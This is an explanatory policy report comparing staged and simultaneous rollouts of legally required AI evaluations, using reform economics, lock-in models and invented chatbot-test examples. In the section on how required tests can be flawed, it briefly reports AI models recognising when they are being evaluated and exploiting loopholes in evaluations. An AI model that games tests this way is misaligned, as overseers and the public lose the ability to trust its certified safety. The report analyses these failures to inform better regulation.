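# Staged versus simultaneous rollout of binding AI evaluation requirements

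## What staged and simultaneous rollouts are, and how a required test can be flawed

A binding evaluation requirement is a legal duty to have an AI system, or the company that develops it, tested, assessed or audited, with a penalty for not doing so. Governments have only recently begun to write such duties, and the available tests are also new. A test may be flawed, so that unsafe systems pass or sound ones fail, but legislators still have to decide who must take it and when.

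In early December 2026, Massachusetts lawmakers were considering a version of this question. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reported that the state Senate had passed a provision under which independent evaluators would test the most capable AI models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill lacks this provision, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree on a text.

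### Two rollouts, and four choices inside one of them

Under a simultaneous rollout, the whole requirement applies to everyone it covers from one date, though companies may get long notice. A law that passes in 2026 and takes full effect for everyone in 2028 is still simultaneous, because nobody has to take the test before 2028 and there may be no results until then. Under a staged rollout, the requirement takes effect in steps. A government may first run a pilot, which is a limited trial it learns from before deciding on wider use.

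"Staged" covers four separate choices, which a legislator can combine freely: who takes the test first, which parts of the test come first, when penalties begin, and whether the testing method can change. Suppose, for example, that a country wants to regulate chatbots that advise people about medical symptoms. Its health agency has written 1,000 patient messages, each describing an emergency, and a chatbot passes if it sends the patient to urgent care in at least 950 cases.

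| Form of rollout | What the invented law would require |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | From January 2028, every company offering such a chatbot must submit a passing result or pay a fine. |
| Staged by who is covered | Companies with over five million users take the test from 2028, all others from 2030. |
| Staged by what is tested | Messages about heart attacks and strokes apply from 2028, messages about sick children from 2030. |
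| Staged by penalty | Every company takes the full test and reports its score from 2028. Fines for failing begin in 2030. |
| Staged by method | Every company must test from 2028, but the agency may rewrite the messages and the pass mark each year until 2031. |

The agency would learn different things from these arrangements. If only the largest companies take the test in 2028, fewer patients depend on a wrongly awarded pass. But unlike a two-person start-up, large companies have doctors and lawyers on staff, so a trouble-free first year is a poor guide to how the test will work in 2030. Researchers call this problem site selection, meaning that the places or firms in a trial differ from those the rule will later cover. Delaying the fines gives the agency results from every company, including the start-up. It also removes much of the reason to cheat, so the early scores will be less distorted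 than those recorded once the fines apply.

A law can stage coverage, content and penalties on a timetable fixed years ahead without ever requiring anyone to check whether the test works. Such a timetable gives companies time to adjust, which is the usual economic case for phasing in a new rule. But a staged rollout allows learning only if someone has the early results and the power to change the next step.

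The simplest argument for staging comes from software engineering. *Policy changes should be rolled out gradually*, a post on an online forum, describes how programmers try a change internally, set up monitoring, move a growing share of traffic to the new version and keep a way to return to the old one. The analogy works well for the order of these steps but less well for monitoring. A broken web page produces an error within seconds, but when a test passes a dangerous chatbot, the certificate looks like any other, and the agency learns of the mistake only when a hospital reports harm, if at all.

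### A duty to test and a method of testing

A law can require companies to be evaluated without prescribing the method. For example, a legislature could require every company at once to have an assessor check how often its chatbot misses emergencies, and publish the result. The law would not have to specify a test, such as scoring 950 on a particular set of messages.

Much existing regulation already calls for AI evaluation without specifying in detail how to do it, according to El Filali and Bedar (2026) in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. They cite the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art" but offers little guidance on what that involves. The voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, calls for documented test sets and metrics but does not state how much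 testing is enough. El Filali and Bedar interpret this lack of detail as deliberate, since a method written into law would soon be obsolete.

The EU leaves much of the detail on accuracy for high-risk systems to harmonised standards. These are European technical standards that give companies a legal presumption of compliance once the EU's Official Journal cites them. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) doubts that these standards will settle the choices that depend on context and values. In the chatbot case, such a choice would be how many healthy people it is acceptable to send to hospital to catch one more stroke, which careful statistics cannot determine.

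*From Principles to Rules* (2024) uses the distinction to propose a sequence for regulating the most capable AI systems. Policymakers should begin with binding high-level principles, such as that these systems be safe and secure, have regulators and third parties closely monitor developers' compliance, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Some requirements could be specific rules from the start. The recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that safety practices are immature and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The paper acknowledges that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules.

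The judging assumption matters most. An open method lets the company choose the test, and the company has the most to gain from a lenient one. A regulator with little expertise may not notice that the test is lenient. Scores from different tests are also hard to compare, so an odd result does not stand out. Leaving the method open avoids locking in a single bad test, but the regulator may accept many bad ones.

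### How a required test can be flawed

An evaluation is flawed if its result does not support the legal conclusion based on it. The most worrying outcome is false assurance, where a system passes but lacks the property the test is meant to establish. This can leave people worse off than having no test if patients and hospitals are less careful because the system is certified.

The most common suspicion about any test is that it measures the wrong thing. A chatbot that answers every message with "go to hospital" scores 1,000 out of 1,000 on the invented test, because the agency included no cases of harmless headaches. Real measures have similar gaps. ROUGE, a widely used score for machine-written summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. El Filali and Bedar note that a high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the summary is true. Ho, Martin and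 Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, give the example of a bar exam used as a proxy for legal reasoning. They add that benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, cover static outputs but not what happens when real users interact with a system or try to break it.

A test can also aim at the right thing but give unstable results, partly by chance. A chatbot that handles 94 per cent of emergencies correctly in the long run falls just short of a 95 per cent pass mark. If the agency draws 1,000 fresh messages for each sitting, and one error does not make another more likely, the chatbot still has about one chance in ten of passing. With 100 messages, its chance rises to 44 per cent. An AI system's score can also shift a good deal with details such as the spacing of the text or the format of the prompt. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which examines tests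 of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), argues that evaluators overstate the validity and precision of such tests, though it does not call the tests worthless. The paper treats this overstatement as a problem of scientific quality in academic comparisons and as a governance failure in safety certification and regulatory claims.

Gaming means raising the result without improving what the test is meant to measure. The simplest way is to take the test repeatedly. Five attempts at the 1,000-message version give the 94 per cent chatbot about a 41 per cent chance of at least one pass. A company can also train its model on the test questions, sometimes by accident because they are already in the training data. The model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,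 2026) found that both evaluation awareness and models' use of loopholes in evaluations had become more common.

Even a sound test becomes less useful over time. Once every model scores close to the maximum, a benchmark no longer distinguishes better models from worse ones. El Filali and Bedar say this now takes months, when it used to take years. They cite the benchmark designer Ofir Press, who holds that a new test is useless if the best model already scores 80 per cent on it. His rule does not fully apply to legal requirements, because a regulator wants good systems to pass. But if every chatbot passes in a given year, the regulator cannot tell from the scores alone whether every chatbot is safe or developers have learned the test.

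A required test can also be flawed if the company being tested picks and pays the assessor, who then has a reason to pass it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind recent bills on AI auditors, says in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". Making the audit compulsory guarantees the assessors' income without removing this conflict. A commenter quoted in *Required Evaluations* (2024), published by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, thought that market incentives probably favour lax audits and that government therefore has to bolster auditors' independence.

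Different flaws appear under different conditions. A small pilot can reveal instability in an afternoon by running the test twice. Gaming and lenient assessors are likely to appear only when a pass is worth money, so a pilot without penalties may miss them. Ageing takes time to show, however many companies are involved.

### How a flawed test becomes hard to change

Entrenchment occurs when a test known to be flawed stays in force because changing it is legally, politically or commercially difficult. Habit alone can produce a mild form of it, as with the AI benchmarks discussed in The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), which no law required. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told the publication that even a poor benchmark is hard to abandon once it is widely used, because people want to compare each new model with earlier ones.

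Making a test a legal requirement makes it even harder to change, because rulemaking is slow. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that under US administrative law, criteria for certifying AI models would probably count as substantive rules, so an agency would generally have to publish a draft and take public comments before changing them. It would also have to back its criteria with evidence and apply them consistently. These safeguards protect companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but they also make an outdated test harder to replace. The paper argues that an agency with the power to certify models must therefore keep the power to restructure its certification quickly.

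A company that has spent money building its records and staff around one test has reason to resist a different one, especially if the old test keeps out smaller rivals. In its comments to NTIA, the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, though another group replied that this was modest compared with the cost of developing the system. Assessors have even more at stake, because their training, software and licences may all depend on the existing method, and a legislature would naturally consult them about replacing it.

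Courts can add to the inertia by deferring to the written rule. When a patient sues over a missed stroke, a judge may well start by asking whether the company passed the prescribed test, and may never ask whether the test was any good. A presumption of compliance has a similar effect, because it gives a company that knows of a better test a legal reason to keep using the official one.

Before these costs build up, somebody therefore has to notice the flaw, usually by comparing test results with what happened afterwards. The people in charge have to believe it, perhaps against the word of companies that passed, and somebody with the authority to correct the test has to do so. Research for the UK's Food Standards Agency found regulators who had done something close to this by trying out a programme before its full launch, seeing which parts worked and changing their approach where something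 had gone wrong. One ran its pilots for longer but over smaller areas. These are the regulators' own accounts, and they show that a pilot can lead to a correction, but not how often it does.

### How few duties bind so far

Calls for AI testing are far more common than laws that compel it. Lost Coast Outpost reported in October 2026 that nearly 30 countries had backed a joint statement in favour of independent evaluation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest count of what governments have put in writing. It covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 in jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer, which excludes the United States and China. It also excludes defence, and rules with no specific bearing on general-purpose AI.

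The survey found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and four of those require someone to carry out an evaluation. Two of the four, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law, apply to the company that built the model. According to the survey's abstract, however, only the EU places a binding duty on developers. Chile, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with duties of this kind but have not passed any of them.

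The provisions also give little detail on method. Ninety of the 136 allow self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party; some allow both. The great majority name a type of test but not the threshold, the benchmark or the condition for failing. Another twenty-three set up institutes, toolkits or similar resources without requiring anyone to be tested. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The others would have no power to correct a flaw or a danger, even if they convinced everyone that it existed.

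A count of provisions is a rough measure, since one strict article can matter more than fifty pages of guidance. Even so, most of these governments appear not to have set a testing method in law yet, so they can still choose between a staged and a simultaneous rollout. It also means there is very little direct evidence from AI on which rollout works better.

### Acting early or waiting

This difficulty is called the evidence dilemma. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026), Scott Singer and eleven others write that AI changes so fast that a premature response "risks entrenching ineffective policies", while delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. Bengio and colleagues had described the dilemma in nearly the same terms in February, but Stephen Clare worked on both reports, so they are not fully independent.

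Opponents of compulsory evaluation warn against moving too early. Several commenters told NTIA that mature standards for auditing AI did not yet exist and that the costs would fall hardest on small firms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that waiting is also dangerous, because too high a bar for evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. It cites the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 as beneficiaries of calls for more evidence that delayed regulation. It recommends that the first AI rules be designed to produce evidence.

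The dilemma is sharper when a test is harder to change later. If a legislature could replace a bad test in a month, it would lose little by acting early. Staging is meant to keep the test easy to change while results come in, but it leaves some people unprotected in the meantime. California's law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, puts gathering evidence first, relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Such a law can also become entrenched. Ziosi and her co-authors expect California's initial choices, such as which companies to cover and how much detail to demand, to shape how the state manages these risks for years.

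## What formal models say about trying a rule first

Most formal work on this choice comes from economics. In the early 1990s, economists disagreed over whether formerly communist countries should introduce markets in steps or all at once, and several built models to compare the two. A government that requires AI evaluations faces a similar problem, since it can learn from a first step only by delaying the rest. The models show which quantities determine the better rollout, but nobody has measured those quantities for AI tests, so the models can't be used to determine which rollout is better.

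### How many audits it takes to find a flaw

Suppose the medical chatbot test described earlier has a flaw, and any one audit has a probability *p* of revealing it. The audit therefore misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*. If the audits are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one reveals it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance that one audit reveals the flaw | Chance that 5 audits reveal it | Chance that 50 audits reveal it |
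|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% |

A pilot with five companies will usually find a common flaw. If three companies in ten sell a chatbot that tells every user to go to hospital, the pilot will probably include at least one of them. But if the test fails only for chatbots that answer in several languages, and one company in twenty sells one, a five-company pilot will miss the flaw more than three-quarters of the time. A regulator who wanted a 95 per cent chance of finding it would need 59 audits, which may be more than the whole industry can supply.

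The formula also overstates the chance of finding a flaw when the audits resemble each other. Five chatbots may all run on the same underlying model, or one assessor may check all five and overlook the same thing each time. In the extreme case, five audits reveal no more than one, and the chance of finding the common flaw falls from 83 to 30 per cent. A regulator may therefore learn more from a more varied pilot than from a bigger one. Real pilots are often unrepresentative, so *p* in the pilot may differ from *p* across the industry.

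Adding companies to a pilot without penalties would do little to reveal gaming that appears only when failing is penalized. In such a pilot, *p* is close to zero, so five hundred audits would find about as much as five.

### A five-year example

The formula gives the chance of finding a flaw but doesn't show whether finding it is worth the delay. The following example, with invented numbers, covers both.

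A country has 50 chatbot companies and a test that has a 40 per cent chance of being flawed. Applied to all 50, a sound test prevents 10 points of harm to the public a year. A flawed one does 5 points of harm a year, because people trust chatbots that should have failed. Having no test counts as zero. Under the staged rollout, five companies take the test in the first year, which brings no benefit in itself, and all 50 take it from the second year. The agency always fixes any flaw it finds in the pilot. Under the simultaneous rollout, all 50 companies take the test from the start. If a flaw emerges in the first year of full coverage, the agency amends the rule with probability *r*. Otherwise, the flaw remains until the end of the five-year period.

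This example assumes a common flaw (*p* = 0.30) and a rule that is hard to amend (*r* = 0.3). Under the simultaneous rollout, a sound test brings 5 × 10 = 50 points. A flawed test loses 5 points in its first year, by the end of which 50 audits have almost certainly revealed the flaw. The agency then has a 30 per cent chance of fixing it, so the remaining four years average 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 20 = −2 points, for a total of −7. The expected value of the simultaneous rollout is therefore 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 7 = 27.2 points.

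Under the staged rollout, a sound test yields only 4 × 10 = 40 points, because the pilot takes a year. If the test is flawed, the pilot finds the flaw 83 per cent of the time, and the repaired test also yields 40. In the other 17 per cent of cases, the flawed test goes out to all 50 companies and loses 5 points in the second year. The last three years are worth 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 15 = −1.5, for a total of −6.5. An initially flawed test therefore yields about 32.2 points on average, and the expected value of the staged rollout is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 32.2 = 36.9.

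The table repeats the calculation for a rarer flaw and for a rule that is easy to amend. Its last two columns separate the difference between the rollouts into the loss from running the full requirement for one year less and the gain from fixing flaws before they spread. Rounding causes small mismatches.

| *p* | *r* | Staged | Simultaneous | Cost of the delay | Gain from early fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
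| 0.30 | 0.3 | 36.9 | 27.2 | 5.8 | 15.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 38.7 | 41.6 | 9.4 | 6.5 |

Staging is better when flaws are common and rules are hard to amend. When flaws are rare, the pilot finds too little to justify the lost year. When the rule is easy to amend, the pilot finds many flaws, but the agency would soon have fixed most of them anyway. Staging is better if the agency can amend the full rule less than about 76 per cent of the time when flaws are common, or less than about 15 per cent of the time when they are rare.

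Some of these results are sensitive to the assumptions. Raising the pilot from five companies to seven puts staging slightly ahead for the rare flaw when *r* is 0.3, although the example leaves out the cost of the extra audits. The initial probability that the test is flawed also matters. With a common flaw and a rule that is hard to amend, staging is worthwhile only if that probability is above about one in five. If legislators are nearly certain that a test works, they have little reason to wait a year to confirm it.

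### The value of being able to turn back

The gain from early fixes is an example of what economists call option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. Option value is central to *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995). In its model, based on Eastern Europe's move to a market economy, a government chooses the order of reforms and whether to introduce them gradually or all at once in a "big bang", without knowing how they will turn out.

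Lecture slides from the Athens University of Economics and Business, AUEB's *Transition*, set out the comparison for a package of two reforms. In slightly simplified notation, the value of the gradual plan is

*G* = (1 − δ)*P* + δ*B* + δ*V*.

*B* is the value of introducing both reforms at once. The gradual plan reaches that point one period later, so the formula multiplies *B* by δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much people care about the future. *P* is the value of living with the first reform alone, and is negative if half a reform is worse than none. *V* is the option value of being able to stop after the first reform. If the government learns bad enough news from that reform, it can undo it and accept the losses, which may be much smaller than those from going through with the second.

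*V* is positive only if some possible result of the first step would lead the government to reverse it. If officials will extend a pilot whatever its results, the pilot has no option value. It may still help companies prepare, but in this formula it cannot do better than the big bang unless the first step is valuable in itself.

The kind of uncertainty also matters. Sometimes everyone knows how many people a reform will help and how many it will hurt, but not who they will be. The AUEB slides show that going gradually then does at best as well as the big bang, because the first step reveals nothing about whether the whole package is worth having. Gradualism can win only when the overall result is in doubt. At least on these assumptions, doubts about whether a test detects dangerous chatbots can justify staging AI evaluation requirements, but not doubts about which companies will end up paying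 the most.

In *On the speed of economic reform*, Merlevede and Schoors (2005) studied the trade-off using data from 25 countries leaving communism. They estimated that a one-point rise in an index of reform cut economic growth by about 12 percentage points in the same year and added about 3 points in each later year. They then simulated fast and slow reform in an average country. A fairly small chance of having to reverse the reforms was enough to make the gradual path better. The estimate of the immediate drop in growth is imprecise, and national economic growth is very different from the accuracy of a chatbot test. The study is more useful as evidence that even unlikely reversals can matter if they do enough damage.

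Staging is useful both when a rule is expensive to reverse and when it is unlikely to be reversed. In the Eastern European models, a government can undo a failed reform, but only at a high cost. In the chatbot example, fixing the rule costs nothing, but the agency often cannot get the change adopted. A real evaluation rule may have both problems, since an amendment can take years and then require every company to rebuild its records.

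The example also assumes that legislators know the test has a 40 per cent chance of being flawed. In practice they would be guessing. Erbas (2002), in *Primeron Reforms in a Second-Best Ambiguous Environment*, examines reforms whose chances of success are unknown. He argues that it may be better to defer some of them until more information arrives, but only if some are not certain to succeed and waiting is no worse than having to reverse them.

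More uncertainty can weaken the case for going in steps. Kort, Murto and Pawlina (2005), in *The Value of Flexibility in Sequencing Irreversible Investment*, modelled a company that can complete a project in one go or, at a higher total cost, in two stages. They found that the more unpredictable the market is, the less extra cost the company should accept for the right to split the project. Suppose the first stage earns twice as much as the second for the same outlay, future income loses 6 per cent of its value per year of waiting, and the market grows by 1 per cent a year on average. Their formula then gives a maximum extra cost of about 15 per cent when the market's annual volatility is 10 per cent, and about 9 per cent when it is 35 per cent.

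The reason is that the two stages let the company fine-tune its timing, which is worth less when the market soon jumps far from whatever point the company picked. Completing the first stage also teaches the company nothing about the market, which moves on its own, whereas the pilot in the chatbot example produces the information. The result of Kort and colleagues therefore weakens a common argument for pilots, though it does not refute the case for them. Uncertainty about AI is a reason to stage a requirement only if the first stage reduces that uncertainty, because a phase-in that only lets time pass still has the extra costs of splitting.

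### Which part should come first

Reforms are complementary when each works better with the other in place. Letting shops set their own prices may achieve little while the state still owns all the shops. This was the main argument for "big bang" reform, and it can apply to evaluation rules too. A duty to test chatbots and a duty on hospitals to report injuries are complementary, because without the reports nobody can tell which passes were mistakes. If the test comes in 2028 and the reports in 2030, the agency spends two years collecting scores it cannot check. The agency would do better to start both duties together and stage the requirement by company.

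Roland (2003), in *Transition*, accepts that complementarity between reforms matters but denies that they must therefore be introduced together. When two reforms depend on each other, a country that has introduced only one will find it hard to stop there and must either add the second or reverse the first. If the first has gone well, voters will accept a less popular second one to avoid losing what they have gained. On this view, a government should start with the reforms most likely to go well, because starting with a painful one invites a backlash that ends the whole programme.

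Supporters of the big bang replied that those who benefit from a half-finished reform will defend it. For example, if only large chatbot companies had an official certificate, they would have a reason to oppose extending the test to smaller rivals. Roland finds this reply inconsistent, because if the parts of a reform depend on each other as strongly as these supporters claim, a half-finished reform is unstable and cannot last. But the inconsistency disappears if the half-finished reform is bad for the public and good for the few companies with influence over the next step.

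Early success can also turn voters against a reform. Willems (2012), in *Essays on optimal experimentation*, develops a model with Sweder van Wijnbergen in which voters know that a reform will benefit 68 per cent of them and hurt the other 32 per cent by the same amount. The government reforms one sector after another, and everyone in the first sectors gains. Once 40 per cent of the population has gained, the remaining 60 per cent must contain all the losers, with 28 winners for every 32 losers, so its members expect to lose on average. They are a majority, and they vote to stop a reform that would have benefited most of the population.

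The model offers one explanation for cases such as Slovakia's, where a reforming government lost the 2006 election even though the economy was growing by 6.3 per cent and unemployment had fallen from around 20 per cent to 10.6. *Walk the Line* (Jain, Majumdar and Mukand, 2013) also shows formally that a reform can run into a political impasse while it is succeeding.

Roland and Willems reach different conclusions because early success can reassure or alarm those still waiting. It reassures people who doubt that the reform works at all, but alarms those who believe that a fixed share of people must lose. Willems also considers voters who are unsure how large that share is. They are less alarmed, unless they suspect that the government deliberately put the likely winners first. An AI test can produce either reaction. A start-up that sees large companies pass easily may conclude that the test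 is cheap, or that the agency wrote it for large companies. Willems argues that reforming one region after another, as China did, can avoid the problem under some conditions.

Ordering the stages to build support can also make flaws in the test harder to find. The stage most likely to bring good news is one that companies pass easily, such as a stage testing messages about heart attacks that every chatbot already handles well. A legislator who wanted to expose the test's weaknesses would start with ambiguous cases, such as a feverish child, where doctors disagree about the right answer. Those cases would produce both complaints and information. These reform models are designed to keep a coalition together, not to find the best order for exposing a bad test, so they help only if the test is worth keeping.

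### Plans that stop halfway

A staged plan relies on a future government to carry out its later stages. In *Economic reforms and political constraints*, Martinelli and Tommasi (1995) question whether such plans are credible. In their model, reforms hurt well-organised interest groups. If governments cannot bind themselves in advance and these groups have a veto, only far-reaching reforms have any hope of success, even when they are quite costly. Economists call a staged plan under these conditions time-inconsistent, which means that the government will no longer want to carry it out, or be able to, when the time comes. Martinelli and Tommasi use the model to try to explain why several Latin American countries chose radical reform.

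In a hypothetical case, a law proposed in 2026 would require large chatbot companies to take the test from 2028 and small ones from 2030. The large companies would accept the law on condition that the small ones follow. But they have seen legislatures drop such deadlines before, and they expect the small companies to persuade the legislature to drop theirs in 2029, so they block the law. A single law that applied to everyone in 2028 might pass, because it would not depend on the later vote.

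Staging does worse in the five-year example if the legislature sometimes drops the requirement after the pilot, whatever the pilot found. With a common flaw and a rule that is hard to amend, staging led simultaneous rollout by 36.9 points to 27.2. It loses this lead if the chance of continuing after the pilot falls below about 74 per cent. A government that abandons one plan in three should therefore prefer simultaneous rollout, even though it would be stuck with more bad tests.

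Writing the later dates into the original law solves part of the problem, because the small companies would then need a new law to escape, and anyone with a veto could block it. *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010) shows formally that reversals are less likely when many actors can block a change. But the same vetoes also protect a bad test. In the five-year example, many vetoes make the legislature more likely to complete the plan but make it less likely that the agency can amend the rule, so *r* is low. *Veto players and policy trade-offs* (Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein, 2010) examines this tension between sustaining policies and adjusting them.

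A legislature can partly avoid the tension by fixing in law the date when small companies become subject to the requirement, while letting the agency rewrite the test without a new vote. Small companies then cannot easily escape the requirement, and the agency can fix a flaw discovered among large companies before the test applies to small ones. If the law also fixes the test, a flawed test extends to small companies automatically, and officials who want to stop that face the same vetoes as companies trying to escape the requirement.

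Without staging, there may also be no rule at all. In *Design of Reforms with Time–Inconsistent Voters*, Hwang and Möllerström (2017) study voters who put off costs they know are worth bearing. These voters would delay a reform even longer if they could not have it gradually. Martinelli and Tommasi blame the government's inability to keep its word, but here the problem is the voters' own impatience, and gradual reform is the remedy. Whether staging helps or hurts a bill's chances therefore depends on who is holding it up. Staging can win over people who dislike immediate costs, but it will not reassure a company that expects its competitors to avoid theirs.

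### Why *r* may fall after a test spreads

In the five-year example, the agency always fixes a flaw during the pilot but often fails to fix it when all 50 companies are using the test. Models of technological lock-in give one reason to expect this difference.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the classic case, the QWERTY keyboard. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and several rival layouts were on sale. By the mid-1890s, the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better machines were removing the mechanical problem the layout was designed to reduce. David attributes this to three conditions. The typist's skill had to match the machine, each layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and typists could not easily recover their investment in learning. Manufacturers could change a keyboard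 at little cost, whereas typists would have had to retrain, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

An evaluation regime can meet the same conditions, since companies and assessors both invest in a particular test. Trained assessors, who correspond to the typists, are probably the scarce resource. Replacing the 1,000 patient messages in the chatbot test would be easy compared with retraining everyone who knows how to administer and defend the old ones.

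Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, shows how an inferior technology can win even when everyone chooses sensibly. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces the payoffs from one version of the model. The first person to adopt technology A receives 10, and the payoff grows by 1 for every ten earlier users of A. Technology B starts at 4 and grows by 3 for every ten earlier users of B. B would be better for everybody once more than 30 people used it. But each newcomer chooses A because it offers at least 10, while B, with no users yet, offers only 4. After 90 people have chosen A, the next one receives 19, but would have received 31 from B if those 90 people had chosen B instead.

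In another version, people have different tastes and arrive in random order. Eventually one technology gets so far ahead that even people who prefer the other choose it, and which one gets ahead depends on chance. Taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo the outcome. People who look ahead may make it worse, because they choose whichever technology they expect to win.

An AI benchmark can get ahead in this way before any law requires it, and a legislature may then write it into the rule. Leaving the method open during the first stage would not necessarily help, since companies might settle on the test that is cheapest at first. A pilot that assigns different tests to different companies would be more likely to reveal the value of a test that, like technology B, starts slowly.

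Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner added the problem of moving first in a 1985 model, in which firms use an old standard and a better one becomes available. If the firms have the same preferences and know this about each other, they all switch. If each is unsure whether the others will follow, they may all keep the old standard even when they would all rather switch. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia.

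Researchers disagree about how often any of this happens. According to Puffert, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that the evidence for a greatly superior rival to QWERTY came from dubious experiments. They cite studies that put the rival's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. They also argue that people who can foresee a better outcome have a reason to bring it about. The owner of technology B, for example, could sell it below cost until enough people used it. Puffert replies that lock-in matters most when nobody can foresee which option will turn out better, and cites David's point that lock-in may happen before the payoffs are known. His reply applies well to AI tests, because a regulator who already knew which test was best would not need a pilot.

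The critics' other point, about coordination, is stronger for AI tests than for keyboards. A regulator can order every company to change tests on the same day, which no one could do with every typist in America, so companies need not fear moving alone. The cost of retraining and the slow legal procedures for changing a rule remain, but a legislature has some control over both. It can keep *r* high by giving the agency power to amend the test quickly, and in the five-year example a high enough *r* makes the simultaneous rollout the better choice.

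Staging does not always keep a test easy to change. Dewatripont and Roland found that companies may invest more under a gradual reform because they have less to gain by waiting. In an earlier version of the paper, Dewatripont and Roland (1993) add that this investment can make the reforms harder to reverse. They count this as an advantage because they worry that good reforms might not last. An evaluation rule that has passed its pilot will attract investment in the same way. If the pilot missed a flaw, companies and assessors will build on the flawed test with more confidence than they would have without a pilot.

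### What happens when the assumptions fail

The five-year example assumes that any flaw in the test is present from the first day, so one pilot at the start can catch it. But AI tests become outdated, and a pilot in 2028 cannot catch a flaw that first appears in 2030. Being able to amend the rule later therefore matters more than the length of the pilot, and the agency needs to keep auditing after full coverage is reached.

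The example also assumes that companies behave during the pilot as they will when the rule applies in full. Suppose instead that the common flaw is gaming, and the pilot carries no penalties. The pilot then finds nothing, while each audit under the full requirement still has a 30 per cent chance of revealing the flaw. With *r* at 0.3, the staged rollout is worth 21.4 points and the simultaneous one is still worth 27.2. The pilot has taken up a year and left everyone wrongly believing that the test works.

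A short pilot may not reveal gaming of the test, even if it carries penalties. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which AI developers, customers, funders and a regulator respond to test scores over 40 rounds, with the main actors making monthly decisions. Without being programmed to cheat, the developers gradually learned from their scores which investments raised results fastest, and a gap opened between the scores and what customers got. The simulation compares public with secret test questions and does not test rollouts directly, and Dave and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses. One hypothesis that follows from its design is that a pilot lasting a few months could end before developers have learned how to game the test.

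Finally, the agency has to act on what the pilot finds. If it never does, the staged rollout in the example is again worth 21.4 points, the same as if the pilot had found nothing. With a common flaw and *r* at 0.3, the agency has to fix at least 37 per cent of the flaws that the pilot reveals for staging to be worth more than simultaneous rollout. It may fix fewer, because the officials who designed the test may not want to admit a mistake. The example also leaves out the opposite error, in which a few odd results lead the agency to rewrite a sound test. A legislature can reduce both risks by deciding before the pilot starts which results would stop the extension and who has the power to stop it.

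## Randomised trials of audits and regulations

Even after an agency decides which results would stop a rollout, it must work out whether the test caused them. Suppose hospitals report ten missed emergencies for every 100,000 chatbot users in 2027, and six in 2028, the first year of compulsory testing. The test may have worked, or the chatbots may have improved because the companies moved to a better underlying model. If all 50 companies began testing on the same day, the agency will struggle to tell which, because it has no untested companies for comparison.

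In a staged rollout, companies still waiting for their start date serve as a temporary comparison group. If the rate fell from ten to six at tested companies and from ten to seven at waiting companies, the test probably accounts for only one point of the four-point drop. If it fell to six in both groups, the test has probably had no effect yet.

### Choosing the order by lottery

This comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise alike. They are not if the largest companies go first, because their chatbots may be safer for reasons unrelated to the test. A lottery removes this problem. In a stepped-wedge design, groups join in random order until everyone is covered. The 50 chatbot companies might join in five groups of ten:

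| Year | Companies that must test | Companies still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10 | 40 |
| 2029 | 20 | 30 |
| 2030 | 30 | 20 |
| 2031 | 40 | 10 |
| 2032 | 50 | 0 |

The design gets its name from its chart, where the number of companies that must test rises in steps. The agency can compare each company with its own past and with companies still waiting to start. Because the groups start in different years, the agency is less likely to mistake a general improvement in chatbots for an effect of the test. The design also suits a legislature that has already decided to cover every company, because the lottery determines only the order in which they start.

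The main drawback is that the last ten companies' users go without the test's protection until 2032. Companies may also prepare before their turn, which makes the test look less effective than it is. From 2032 no comparison group remains, so the design is little help with a flaw that first appears in 2033.

Ho and colleagues want randomised trials to be part of AI governance, but AI makes such trials harder to run. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the usual problems in studies that give only some participants access to an AI system: people in the control group use AI anyway, effects spread between participants, and developers update the model during the study. The paper recommends randomising whole groups where effects are likely to spread, and keeping the model version fixed.

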